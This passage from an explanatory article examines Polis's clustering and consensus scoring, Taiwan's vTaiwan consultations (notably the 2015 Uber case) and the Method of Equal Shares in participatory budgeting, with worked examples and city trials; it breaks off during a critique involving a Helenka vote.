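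Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which pulls people who voted on few statements towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, it multiplies each participant's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number that the participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction. The designers concede that the correction can be too strong, because the routing shows the more divisive statements first.

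Polis finds the groups with a standard method called k-means. It places k centre points on the map, assigns everyone to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. Polis tries from two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly. To stop the display from flickering as votes arrive, it switches to a different number of groups only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

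Participants can see the map while they vote if the convener allows it. At the end, an automated report lists the statements that best distinguish each group and those with the widest support. Turning this report into something a government can use takes dozens of hours of human analysis per conversation.

### The consensus score

To find statements that bring the groups together, Polis calculates group-aware consensus. For each group g, it estimates the share who agree with statement c, and then multiplies the shares:

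P(g, c) = (1 + number in g who agree) / (2 + number in g who voted)

C(c) = P(g₁, c) · P(g₂, c) · … over all groups

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator makes the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted, and hardly changes the estimates for large groups. Suppose that 1,000 people fall into groups of 700 and 300, and that all of them vote on two statements about their town.

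| Statement | Agree in the group of 700 | Agree in the group of 300 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the main road | 90% | 50% | 78% | 0.45 |
| Publish all council spending | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Publishing the spending scores higher than the road, even though it has fewer supporters (700, compared with 780 for the road). With two groups, the score is the chance that two people, one drawn at random from each group, both agree. A statement that either group rejects therefore scores close to zero, however large the other group is.

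The product doesn't depend on the groups' sizes, so it can favour a statement that most of a large group doesn't agree with. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give the example of 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, and a statement that 60 of them support. If 60 per cent of each group agree, the score is 0.36. If all 30 in the small group agree but only 30 of the 70 in the large one, it rises to 0.43. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest share of agreement in any group instead, which gives the even split 0.6 and the uneven one 0.43. Blair and colleagues regard both methods as legitimate ideas of what it means to bridge a divide. For a given number of supporters, the Remesh score is highest when the groups agree at equal rates, and the Polis score is highest when equal numbers from each group agree.

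A statement might also win support from every group because it is vague enough for each to read in its own way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this on four Polis datasets, measuring support across groups as the lower of two groups' agreement rates. It found no significant link between that support and a statement's ambiguity. Four datasets are too few to rule out a link, but the result is some evidence that the groups agreed on substance.

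### How far the groups can be trusted

All these scores depend on the groups, which in turn depend on decisions in the code. Polis looks for at least two groups even when opinions aren't really divided, and it can't report more than five. Of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a reported number of groups, 85 had two and only three had five.

Polis recalculates the map and the groups as votes come in, each time starting from the previous result, so the outcome depends partly on the order in which people voted. Gelauff took the final votes from 112 conversations and chose the number of groups from scratch, keeping Polis's other settings. His number matched the reported one in 70 cases, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. He does not claim that his numbers are better.

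He also couldn't reproduce the reported membership of the groups, because the files that Polis exports contain the final state but not the steps that led to it. The random starting point doesn't seem to be the cause, since the results were identical in 97.8 per cent of cases when he restarted the calculation from six different starting points. An outsider can therefore check the vote count on any statement, but not whether the software assigned people to the right groups.

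This could change which statements rank highest. If the software split the 700 people in the example into two groups of 350, each with the same rates of agreement as before, widening the road would score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41, and publishing the spending would score 0.7³, or about 0.34. Their order would reverse without anyone changing a vote.

Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after a conversation closes. They need care with the exported files, which in his collection still contain about 181,000 votes on statements that conveners later rejected. The maintainers, the Computational Democracy Project, agree that the groups are a matter of judgement. Their *Opinion Groups* page says that there is no one "right way" to detect them, and defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret, though old and limited.

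Blair and colleagues propose to avoid the single division of participants. To score a statement, they use every other statement to split participants into those who agree with it and those who do not, measure how well the scored statement bridges each split, and take the average. One version takes every pair of people who support the statement and adds up how often the two disagree about the other statements. In reruns on votes from two French presidential elections and a Polis conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, this method's ranking was considerably less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis ranking. The ranking still depends on which statements people submitted, since ten near-copies of one complaint would count as ten splits.

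### Choosing statements as electing a committee

Social choice theorists describe Polis as an election in which the statements are the candidates. Each agree vote is an approval, and the few statements that reach policymakers form a committee. The simplest way to choose the committee is approval voting, which selects the statements with the highest share of agreement, as Polis does when it lists the majority opinions.

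Suppose the summary has room for ten statements. The group of 700 agrees with ten statements that the group of 300 rejects, and the 300 agree with ten others that the 700 reject. Approval voting fills all ten places with the majority's statements, while a proportional rule would give the minority three. A weaker requirement from the theory of committee elections is that whenever a tenth of the voters all approve one statement, at least one of them should approve something on the final list. Approval voting fails this too, because the 300 are three times that many voters and none of them approves anything on the list.

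Group-aware consensus does not solve the problem in this case. The score is designed to find overlap between groups, and there is none here, so all 20 statements score close to zero. Small corrections in the formula put the majority's ten slightly ahead. Polis does better when it shows what distinguishes each group, because the minority's statements then appear under the minority's own heading. This protects the minority only if the software identifies it as a separate group.

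Committee elections normally assume that everyone has judged every candidate, which is far from true in Polis. Where conveners let the list of statements grow, Gelauff estimates that the median participant voted on 15 per cent of the available statements. Theorists have proved that a method which fixes in advance who sees which statements would need an impractical number of votes to guarantee fair representation. They have also designed an adaptive method that shows new participants the statements that look promising based on earlier votes, and proved it can represent groups fairly even when each person votes on a small fraction of the statements. Polis's routing is adaptive too, but it rewards agreement among all voters, which works against a statement that only 300 people in 1,000 support.

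The designers reply that letting anyone add a statement means some votes will be missing. People who vote on the first day cannot judge a statement written on the fifth unless they return, and few do. The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* page therefore makes handling gaps a basic requirement for its algorithms. This is a good reason not to expect complete ballots, and a fixed questionnaire would remove the tool's main attraction. But it does not justify filling the gaps with averages in particular, and the designers describe their handling of missing data as provisional.

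The gaps are also hard to correct for because they are not random. Blair and colleagues prove that their scores can be estimated from partial votes if every participant has the same chance of voting on a given statement. In a real conversation, someone who left on the first day has no chance of voting on a statement from the second week. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* page suggests that organizers stop accepting new statements halfway through, for instance after one week of a two-week conversation. This gives the last statements time to collect votes, but anyone who arrives in the second week can only vote on what others have written.

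## What Polis did in Taiwan

Taiwan was the first country to use Polis on a national scale, and its 2015 consultation about Uber is the tool's most widely cited success. The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a procedure in which volunteers used Polis to find out where people agreed and then took the results to officials. The Uber case is fairly good evidence that people on opposite sides of a dispute can agree on something, but the evidence that their agreement shaped the law is much weaker.

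### From a protest to a procedure

In March 2014 protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop a trade agreement with China. Half a million people marched on 30 March, and the occupation, known as the Sunflower Movement, ended in April after the speaker accepted a demand for a review process. Members of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers and activists, had broadcast and documented the protest. According to *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of the book *Plurality* that Audrey Tang co-wrote, this work convinced the government that g0v's methods had merit.

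In December 2014 the minister Jaclyn Tsai attended a g0v hackathon, an event where volunteers collaborate on software and policy problems. Participedia reports that she asked them for a platform where the entire nation could discuss policy. The volunteers built vTaiwan in response. *vTaiwan*, a 2018 paper by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, describes the platform as a way for citizens and government to reach "rough consensus" and write laws on digital matters. Tang is one of the paper's five authors, and people who helped build or run vTaiwan have written much of the literature about it.

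g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* divides the process into four stages: proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation*, a 2022 briefing from a German foundation, describes these stages in the Uber case. Facilitators first defined the topic and contacted drivers, taxi companies and policymakers. Next, the public voted in Polis. The organisers then held a two-hour, live-streamed public meeting where the stakeholders refined the results. Finally, officials turned the meeting's proposals into draft rules. Polis therefore supplied the agenda for the meeting that produced the proposals.

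### The Uber conversation

Uber began operating in Taiwan in 2013 and soon came into conflict with taxi drivers. In 2015 several government agencies asked vTaiwan to take up UberX, a service in which drivers carry passengers in their own cars. The question was whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxis and rental companies. In *UberX 自用車載客*, the page introducing the conversation, vTaiwan's organisers promised to ask the transport ministry for a response and then decide whether to start the next stage. They also told participants that the system was meant to find the range of groups and the points those groups shared, not to count people.

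*Sorting a Public*, by Moats and Tseng, reconstructs the conversation from Polis's daily records. A moderator entered the first statements on 30 June 2015, official voting began on 15 July, and the records end on 14 August, though some accounts date the case to August. The records contain 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person. Other sources give higher participant counts, with 3,000 in the online magazine Shareable, more than 4,000 from g0v and more than 4,500 from Bertelsmann Stiftung. These may include people who looked at the conversation without voting.

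The participants were not a random sample. Small and colleagues report that the organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of both genders in different places. They stopped recruiting when they judged they had enough people to gauge public opinion. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast too few votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

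Moderators had a good deal of influence over what people voted on. A moderator submitted the first ten statements, including one calling for insurance for Uber drivers, which later became a main point of agreement. On the second day of voting, participants wrote several long statements accusing the transport ministry of failing to enforce its own order against Uber. The moderator deleted them, possibly because of their length. Someone, probably the moderator, then posted a shorter statement that the government should suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not have to give opinions on the matter. By the end, it had more disagree votes than any other statement.

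Polis found four opinion groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two from the third. Small and colleagues describe the final two as supporters and opponents of Uber. Moats and Tseng consider this division too crude. They drew a network that linked participants to the statements they agreed with, and many links ran from one camp to the other. Supporters wanted Uber to carry insurance, for example, and many opponents liked its low prices. But the network leaves out disagree votes, and Moats and Tseng acknowledge that the polarisation may come mostly from those.

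They also suspect that showing participants two camps hardened the division. The software settled on two groups slightly before the statements turned into praise and criticism of Uber, but it is impossible to tell from a single conversation whether one caused the other. Later summaries are unreliable even on the size of the camps. Democracy Technologies, an online publication, reports that the opponents became far more numerous, but the records show more people in the pro-Uber group at the end.

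### What the two sides agreed on

Both groups wanted safe rides, liability insurance for drivers and fair regulation. They also valued flexible work and accepted that taxi quality was uneven. One of the most popular statements was that the government should respond to the challenge from Uber by improving its supervision of taxis, so that they could match Uber's quality.

The wording of a statement could determine whether people agreed on it. Opponents of Uber rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but did not dispute that taxis could improve. The two groups disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, yet both supported fair regulation. Some of this is common ground that a yes-or-no poll would have missed, but some of the agreement exists only because the statements are general. Two people can both support "fair regulation" and want opposite rules.

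Polis had no weighted routing in 2015, so routing cannot have inflated this agreement.

### From the consultation to the 2019 rule

By Tang's count, 1,875 people attended the live-streamed meeting on 27 August 2015, including representatives of Uber. According to g0v's page, Uber accepted the points of agreement and the government pledged to write all of them into a new regulation. Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that officials sent a draft bill to parliament and that many of the proposals passed. Moats and Tseng report that the transport ministry revised several clauses, but neither account identifies the clauses.

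The dispute continued for another four years. *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price*, an article from the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan, describes this part of the dispute without mentioning the consultation. After the government fined Uber many millions of New Taiwan dollars, the company and the ministry agreed in early 2017 that Uber would work through local car rental firms. Taxi companies complained that Uber was still running a taxi service under another name and undercutting them on price.

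In 2019 the ministry added what became known as the "Uber clause" to its transport regulations. Rental firms could now charge only by the hour or day, and their cars had to return to the garage after each trip. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei that April. Late in the year Uber joined the government's "multipurpose taxi" programme, which requires drivers to hold taxi certificates and plates. Fares rose to roughly those of an ordinary taxi, although Uber kept its app, upfront prices and surge pricing.

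This outcome partly fits what the participants wanted, since Uber stayed and now competes with taxis on more equal terms. But their points of agreement fit the 2017 arrangement about as well, so the agreement cannot explain why the ministry replaced that arrangement two years later.

AmCham Taiwan attributes the change to pressure from the taxi industry ahead of the 2020 presidential election, which both main parties expected to be close. Hochen Tan, a former transport minister, argued in the Taipei Times that the clause's unstated purpose was to exclude Uber and protect established taxi fleets. Neither source is neutral, since the chamber represents business and Tan was writing against the clause. But the terms of the rule support their accounts, because none of the points of agreement that Small and colleagues report called for hourly charging or for cars to drive back empty.

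The consultation may have had more influence on the broader decision to regulate Uber rather than expel it. But Uber's former general manager in Taiwan says the ministry wanted the company to stay, so officials might have reached the same decision without Polis.

### The claim that 80 per cent of cases led to action

Online alcohol sales are another commonly listed vTaiwan topic. Small and colleagues name them alongside Airbnb, corporal punishment and the sharing of sexual images without consent. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* page, vTaiwan deliberately took issues that had an online component, such as internet sales of regulated substances, and had stalled in ordinary lawmaking. Neither source describes what the participants in the alcohol case agreed on or what law followed, so the case can't be counted as a success or a failure on this evidence.

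Advocates usually summarise the whole record by saying that 80 per cent of the issues led to government action. The claim has changed as people repeated it, and *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) gives a version without any percentage.

| Source | Issues | Result claimed |
|---|---|---|
| g0v, on cases to February 2018 | 26 | 80% led to "some decisive government action" |
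| Plurality | 28 | 80% "led to legislative action" |
| Yang and Bachmann | Not given | vTaiwan contributed to 26 pieces of legislation |

The earliest of these versions comes from vTaiwan's own volunteers, and Democracy Technologies also credits the figure to vTaiwan's website. Eighty per cent of 26 is about 21 cases, but g0v's page describes only three: Uber, a law that lets financial technology companies run small experiments outside existing rules, and non-consensual intimate images. For the third, the page mentions an online survey in June and July 2017 but no government action. The page also does not define "decisive government action", so a new law, a revised clause and perhaps a ministry's promise could all count. Plurality gives the same percentage for "legislative action", which is a stricter standard. Yang and Bachmann seem to present the number of cases discussed as a number of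 laws.

Even a full list of outcomes would not show how much vTaiwan affected policy, because the government influences which issues are discussed there. Government agencies requested the Uber consultation, and Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that the government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan. If ministries mostly agree to discuss issues they already plan to act on, a high share of cases will end in action even if officials ignore every statement participants submit. Measuring vTaiwan's effect would require comparing its cases with similar issues that ministries handled in the ordinary way.

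### No duty to respond

When a researcher asked whether the government had to consider vTaiwan's proposals, a volunteer answered in a g0v document, "Officially we have no propositions". One policymaker quoted by Democracy Technologies called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth". The Computational Democracy Project's page seems to contradict this, since it describes participation by agency staff as mandatory, but that requirement probably belongs to a related government programme. Volunteers from g0v ran vTaiwan, while Tang's government office, set up in 2016, created a network of civil servants called participation officers.

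vTaiwan's topics also remained narrow. Bertelsmann Stiftung explains that the long, technical process favours educated people who are comfortable with technology, and that vTaiwan therefore came to deal mainly with digital policy. This makes it a poor test of whether Polis can settle disputes over, say, pensions or land.

vTaiwan relied on sympathetic ministers and volunteers. In *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a study published by Taiwan's digital ministry, Liu and Chiang (2024) write that vTaiwan used political backing to open up the public sector. They warn that such partnerships are vulnerable when political will shifts, and that volunteer projects struggle to keep experienced people. Activity fell after the COVID-19 pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings.

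In March 2024 a volunteer wrote in a g0v chat channel (g0v, 2024) that a draft of the Plurality book described this period as "a relative decline of the platform", and asked whether the group should help revise it. The published chapter refers instead to a "downturn" and to vTaiwan's efforts to revive itself, including a 2023 project with OpenAI on public input into AI. Both versions attribute the decline to the volunteers' workload, the narrow focus and the government having no obligation to respond.

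### Join, the government's own platform

On Join, a petition site that the government runs, the responsible agencies must discuss any proposal that gathers 5,000 supporters and give a reasoned reply. For example, 6,100 people backed a petition for wider access to menstrual cups, and the authorities approved it in March 2017. By June 2022, 289 of the 13,853 proposals submitted, or about 2 per cent, had reached the threshold.

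*Plurality* credits vTaiwan with inspiring Join's design, but the idea of a petition site is older than vTaiwan. OCF's *Howard's Slide Text in SoCP* traces the idea to a national conference on trade and the economy in July 2014, which recommended a site like the White House's We the People.

Join is much more popular than vTaiwan. Plurality estimates that about half the population has used it and that it gets some 11,000 visitors a day. It covers subjects as ordinary as when the school day should start. But taking part requires much less of its users. A petition measures support for one proposal, and Bertelsmann Stiftung finds little in-depth exchange between supporters and opponents. Join has also used Polis at times, but the duty to reply comes from the petition rules and does not depend on how the site combines opinions.

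### The 2024 workshop on AI regulation

vTaiwan was still running consultations in December 2024, when it asked what Taiwan should consider in regulating AI. The Taiwan Network Information Center was co-host, and the organisers wanted to gather input for a proposed basic law on AI. Yang and Bachmann helped to design the event and analysed the results.

By 17 December, 104 people had voted in Polis, which sorted them into five opinion groups averaging about 21 people. Three days later, 44 people came to a workshop in Taipei. They had chosen to attend, some had not voted online, and the organisers collected no demographic data.

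The workshop's organisers reversed the usual use of Polis by selecting the five statements that had most divided the online voters, so that the discussion would deal with real disagreements. Participants rated each statement on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from people with different views, and then rated it again.

The share of people who changed their rating was 53.1 per cent on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data. There were 44 people in the room, so this must be 17 out of 32, and about a quarter of those present did not rate the statement both times. The average rating moved slightly towards disagreement, from −0.03 to −0.34. Thirty per cent changed their rating on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. The largest reported shift in the average, from −0.17 to 0.69, was towards the view that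 governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes.

Yang and Bachmann conclude that deliberation reduced polarisation and built consensus, but the changes in consensus were small. Their consensus index is 1/(1 + the standard deviation of the ratings), so it equals 1 when everyone gives the same rating. For the statement on stereotypes, the index rose from 0.41 to 0.43 as the standard deviation fell from about 1.4 to 1.3. The average rating moved towards agreement with the statement, but the ratings were almost as spread out as before.

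The study had no control group that rated the statements twice without a discussion. Participants could also see the results on a screen as they voted, and Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that this may have drawn participants towards the prevailing opinion. Participants said that they had learned new perspectives, with an average rating of 1.6 on the same scale. Yang and Bachmann do not report whether the workshop changed the proposed law.

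## Participatory budgeting with the Method of Equal Shares

In participatory budgeting, residents' votes decide how a city spends part of its money, whereas Taiwan's government was free to ignore what vTaiwan's participants agreed on. The practice began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and has since spread to more than 7,000 jurisdictions, according to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of voting research. It is especially common in Poland, where the law requires every major city to spend at least 0.5 per cent of its annual budget this way. *Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 42 per cent of Polish cities with over 5,000 residents held such votes in 2021 and spent 627.5 million złoty (zł) through them.

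In 2021 Dominik Peters, Grzegorz Pierczyński and Piotr Skowron published the Method of Equal Shares, a proportional alternative to the rule that most cities use, and in 2023 three towns used it to allocate public money. Few rules from social choice theory have been tested in so many ways, including mathematical proofs and binding votes.

### The greedy rule

The usual rule for participatory budgeting, which researchers call the greedy rule, funds projects from most votes to fewest and skips any project that costs more than the remaining budget.

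| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Voters 1 to 6 |
| B | 40 | Voters 1 to 5 |
| C | 40 | Voters 7 to 10 |

The greedy rule funds A, which has six votes, and spends the remaining 40 on B, which has five. C gets nothing. Voters 1 to 5 receive both projects they voted for, while voters 7 to 10, who are 40 per cent of the electorate, receive none. The rule's flaw is that it still counts voters 1 to 5 at full strength for B after they have received A.

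In Warsaw's Bielany district in 2020, education projects won 33 per cent of the vote, counting each voter equally, but the greedy rule spent only 5 per cent of the money on them. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) write in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* that the rule also tends to favour city centres over less densely populated areas. Because it ranks projects by votes regardless of cost, it encourages proposers to bundle several ideas into one expensive project.

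Cities try to correct these faults with extra restrictions, such as a separate budget for each district or a limit on the cost of a project. These restrictions have odd effects. In 2021 Warsaw residents could vote for new plants along Modlińska street, which was a citywide project, or for new pavement on the same street, which was a project of the Białołęka district. The plants cost 435,000 zł and received 12,463 votes. The pavement cost 630,000 zł and received 1,932 votes. Even within Białołęka, the plants had more than twice as many supporters as the pavement. Only the pavement was funded, because the two projects competed for different budgets.

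A better ballot doesn't remove the fault either. In knapsack voting, each voter chooses a set of projects that fits within the whole budget, which makes people think about costs. But organisers typically still add up the votes and apply the greedy rule. The 2026 survey counts 32 elections on a Stanford University voting platform that used knapsack voting as their main ballot.

### How Equal Shares spends the money

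The Method of Equal Shares starts by dividing the budget equally among the voters. The money is virtual, and a voter's share can only go towards projects that the voter supports. The rule then works in rounds:

1. It finds the projects whose supporters have enough money left between them to cover the cost.
2. For each of these projects, it splits the cost as equally as possible among the supporters. Anyone who cannot pay a full part pays whatever they have left, and the others make up the difference.
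3. It funds the project that takes the smallest fraction of its cost from each supporter who pays in full, and deducts the payments.
4. It repeats these steps until no project has supporters who can pay for it.

Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, give the formula. Let bᵢ be the money voter i has left. A project p is affordable if there is a fraction q, between 0 and 1, for which

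Σ min(bᵢ, q · cost(p)) = cost(p), summed over the voters i who support p.

Each supporter of a project pays the fraction q of its cost, or everything they have left if that is less. In every round, the rule funds the project with the smallest q among those whose supporters can cover the cost.

In the example, each voter starts with 10. A's six supporters would pay 10 each (q = 1/6), B's five supporters would pay 8 each (q = 1/5), and C's four supporters would pay 10 each (q = 1/4). The rule funds A, which has the lowest q, and voters 1 to 6 have no money left. B's supporters can no longer pay for it, but C's supporters still have 40 between them, so the rule funds C. This uses the whole budget, and every voter gets at least one project they support.

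As long as all of a project's supporters can pay an equal share of its cost, q is one divided by the number of supporters, so the project with the most votes wins the round. Once some supporters run short, the project's votes count for less. The method's website calls the adjusted figure, 1/q, the effective vote count. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives the example of a park that costs €250 and has five supporters, three with about €43 left and two with €100. The three cannot afford an equal share of €50, so they pay €43 each and the other two pay about €60.50 each. The €60.50 is 24.2 per cent of the cost, so q is 0.242 and the park's five votes count as about 4.13.

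This version of the rule treats a project's cost as its value to each supporter, so a project costing 60 is worth 60 to everyone who voted for it. Another version, presented in the 2026 survey, counts every project as equally valuable and funds the one with the lowest price per supporter. In the example, it would choose B first, at 8 per supporter, and then C. It would leave 20 unspent and leave A, the project with the most votes, unfunded. Most of the comparisons below use the version based on cost, and this choice has a large effect on the results.

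### The guarantee of extended justified representation

Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron proved that the Method of Equal Shares satisfies a condition called extended justified representation. Under this condition, if a group of voters all support a set of projects that their proportional share of the budget could pay for, at least one of them must get as much out of the final result as that set would have given them.

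In the example, voters 7 to 10 make up 40 per cent of the electorate and all support C, which costs 40 per cent of the budget, so the condition entitles at least one of them to something as good as C. The greedy rule violates the condition because it gives all four nothing. The condition requires more for groups that are larger or whose members agree on more. It extends the weaker requirement that approval voting did not meet when used to choose Polis statements.

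The guarantee covers only groups whose members support the same particular projects. If 40 per cent of a town wants more parks but each of them votes only for a park in their own street, the group has no project in common and is not covered. Even when a group agrees completely, the guarantee ensures only that at least one member is satisfied. It is exact only when every project counts as equally valuable, and approximate when value depends on cost.

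### Money left over

In the example, the voters' shares paid for A and C exactly. Usually money is left over, because some voters support projects that too few other people want, and others have small sums left that don't add up to the price of a project. How much of the budget the basic rule spends depends on the ballots. *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares*, another page on the method's website, gives a figure of about 70 per cent. Faliszewski and colleagues found an average of 32 per cent in Polish cities when all of a city's projects competed in a single vote, and 50 per cent when each district voted separately.

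Equal Shares can leave part of the budget unspent, and *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) explains why cities dislike this. Residents object when the city keeps money that could have paid for projects they voted for, and many governments cut the next budget of an office that underspends. The city therefore needs a way to spend the rest, and the one it chooses can change which projects win.

Suppose voter 10 no longer supports C and votes only for a fourth project, D, which costs 90 and has no other supporters. The rule funds A and then stops, because C's three remaining supporters have only 30 between them. The city still has 40, enough for either B or C. If it spends this by the greedy rule, B wins by five votes to three, and the money goes to people who already have A.

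The alternative is to raise every voter's share by one unit, rerun the whole calculation, and repeat until no further project would fit in the real budget or the next increase would overspend it. With shares of 11, 12 and 13, C's supporters have 33, 36 and 39. With shares of 14, they have 42 and can pay for C. Voters 1 to 5 have 4 each after paying for A, which is not enough for B. The city therefore funds A and C, as it did in the original example.

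Wieliczka used this method in 2023 to allocate 1 million zł. There were 6,586 voters, so each voter's share was initially about 151 zł. The shares were then raised in steps to 313 zł, and the winning projects cost 995,079 zł. At 313 zł each, the voters had about 2.06 million zł in virtual money, twice the real budget. About half of it was never spent, and some voters spent more of their share than others.

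Faliszewski and colleagues compared several ways of completing the method. Treating every voter as having at least a tiny liking for every project did worst on both voters' average satisfaction and fairness. The researchers recommend raising the shares first and then spending what remains by the greedy rule. On their data, this used 99.9 per cent of the budget in citywide votes and 95 per cent in district votes, compared with 98 and 88 per cent for raising the shares alone.

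The repeated runs take a lot of computing. Boehmer and colleagues used a different completion method in their experiments because Wieliczka's was too slow to run on all their data. Researchers have since developed faster versions, and *Komitee Equal Shares* cites one that updates the result as the budget grows instead of starting again each time.

### Wieliczka, Aarau and Świecie

The first three binding uses took place within five months of each other in 2023.

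| | Wieliczka (Poland) | Aarau (Switzerland) | Świecie (Poland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of vote | April | June | September |
| Budget | 1,000,000 zł (about €220,000) | CHF 50,000 | 1,070,000 zł (about €250,000) |
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,800 | 2,553 |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
| Projects funded | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| Ballot | Vote for any number of projects | Give 10 points to at least three projects | Vote for at least three projects |

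In Wieliczka, researchers ran the greedy rule on the same ballots for comparison. Under Equal Shares, 18 per cent of voters received none of the projects they had voted for, compared with 28 per cent under the greedy rule. The average voter got 1.61 of their chosen projects instead of 1.47. The greedy rule would have funded four projects that Equal Shares rejected, with 1,453 votes in total. Equal Shares used the money for 11 others, with 2,414 votes in total. It also spread projects more evenly across the municipality. The greedy rule would have funded nothing in the south and left some residents 6.1 km from the nearest funded project, whereas under Equal Shares nobody lived more than 3.4 km away.

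These figures come from *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), an analysis published on the day of the vote by a team that included all three inventors of the method. The analysis is therefore not independent, but the ballots are in a public library, so anyone can repeat the count.

About half of Wieliczka's voters supported only one project. They account for about three quarters of the people who got nothing, because Equal Shares cannot satisfy someone whose only choice is too expensive for its supporters. Among those who voted for two or more projects, only 9 per cent got nothing. When Świecie, a municipality of 32,800 people, adopted the method a few months later, it responded to this by requiring everyone to vote for at least three projects, according to *Świecie 2023*. It also excluded any project whose share of the voters was less than a third of its share of the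 budget. One project would have taken 48.2 per cent of the budget, so it needed support from about 16.1 per cent of voters. It had 14.7 per cent, and the town removed it before the count.

Aarau's budget was much smaller. It was the city's first participatory budget, and researchers from the universities of Fribourg and Leeds and from ETH Zurich helped run it. The 1,800 voters were about an eighth of the 14,310 people eligible (*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, 2025). Equal Shares funded projects in every district. With the same points, the greedy rule would have funded only citywide projects and projects in the central district. *Aarau Stadtidee 2023* notes that most of the winning projects cost little for the number of points they received.

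Unlike in most reruns, the greedy result in Aarau is the hypothetical one, calculated from ballots that people cast under Equal Shares. The city had explained the method at workshops and told proposers that economical projects would need fewer votes. People might have proposed larger projects, or spread their points differently, if they had expected the greedy rule. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) presents Aarau as a test of two changes made together, the new counting method and the point ballot. Comparing the two results can show the effect of the counting method on those ballots, but not the effect of the whole reform.

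Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland later used the method. Winterthur used it in the Kultur Komitee, a committee of residents that distributes money for culture. *Komitee Equal Shares* describes a version of the rule that keeps the proportional division of a virtual budget but combines members' individual votes with judgments they make in groups, partly online and partly in person. Because this process differs considerably from an ordinary city ballot, it tests voting combined with discussion more than the rule on its own.

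The 2026 survey dates the uses in the three countries to 2023–2025. It names no city that has dropped the method or kept it for a second vote, and *Election Results*, the list on the method's website, covers only the three votes of 2023. A city's decision to use the method again after seeing its results would be better evidence of acceptance than a first trial, when researchers are helping and the novelty attracts attention.

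### Reruns of recorded votes

Most of the evidence that Equal Shares is fairer comes from applying it to ballots from past elections. Faliszewski and colleagues built Pabulib, an open library of more than 650 participatory budgeting elections, mainly Polish, and reran votes from seven large Polish cities. Some of the data go back to 2015.

Warsaw holds separate votes for its districts. If all projects had instead competed in one citywide vote, Equal Shares would have left 6 per cent of voters with no winning project, compared with 16 per cent under the greedy rule, and the average voter would have got 43 per cent more projects. In 93 per cent of the district votes from 2020 to 2023, Equal Shares would also have divided the money among topics such as sport and education more closely in line with how people voted. In Bielany in 2020, education would have received 26 per cent of the spending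 instead of 5.

The reruns also suggest that cities could do without separate district budgets, so that a project like the plants on Modlińska street would compete directly with the pavement. Faliszewski and colleagues measured how far each district's share of the spending was from its share of the voters. Under Warsaw's existing system the average gap was 41 per cent of the fair amount, and under a single citywide vote counted by Equal Shares it was 20 per cent. The citywide Equal Shares vote had the smaller gap in all seven cities.

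The results of Equal Shares also depend less on the form of the ballot than those of the greedy rule. In four cities where people had given points to projects, Faliszewski and colleagues converted every positive score into a vote of support and recounted. Under Equal Shares, between 78 and 87 per cent of the spending went to the same projects, compared with 26 to 56 per cent under the greedy rule. A city that uses Equal Shares can therefore choose the simpler ballot without changing the result much.

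The advantage depends on how the rules count value. When Faliszewski and colleagues had both rules treat all projects as equally valuable, the greedy rule ranked projects by votes per złoty, and the results were similar. Equal Shares left slightly fewer people with nothing but gave voters slightly lower average satisfaction. Much of the benefit in the reruns may therefore come from taking costs into account, which a city could do with a much simpler change to its rule. But that change would guarantee nothing to minorities. If every project costs the same, ranking by votes per złoty is the same as ranking by votes, and a 51 per cent majority can still take the whole budget.

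*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) compared the two rules on 35 Amsterdam elections. Equal Shares did better on every fairness measure in the study but produced slightly lower total voter satisfaction. Nelissen did the study as a master's student, but was not one of the method's inventors, and the result agrees with the Polish ones.

A weakness of all these reruns is that people cast their ballots under different rules. In Warsaw, voters could choose up to 15 projects in their own district and 10 citywide ones, so nobody could support another district's projects. A real citywide vote would have produced different ballots.

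### Expensive projects that most people want

The most serious criticism of Equal Shares is that it can reject a project that nearly everyone supports. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) gives the example of a 2020 vote in Helenka, Poland. One project cost 310,000, the whole budget, and 403 of the 414 voters supported only that project. The other 11 supported only a project that cost 6,000.

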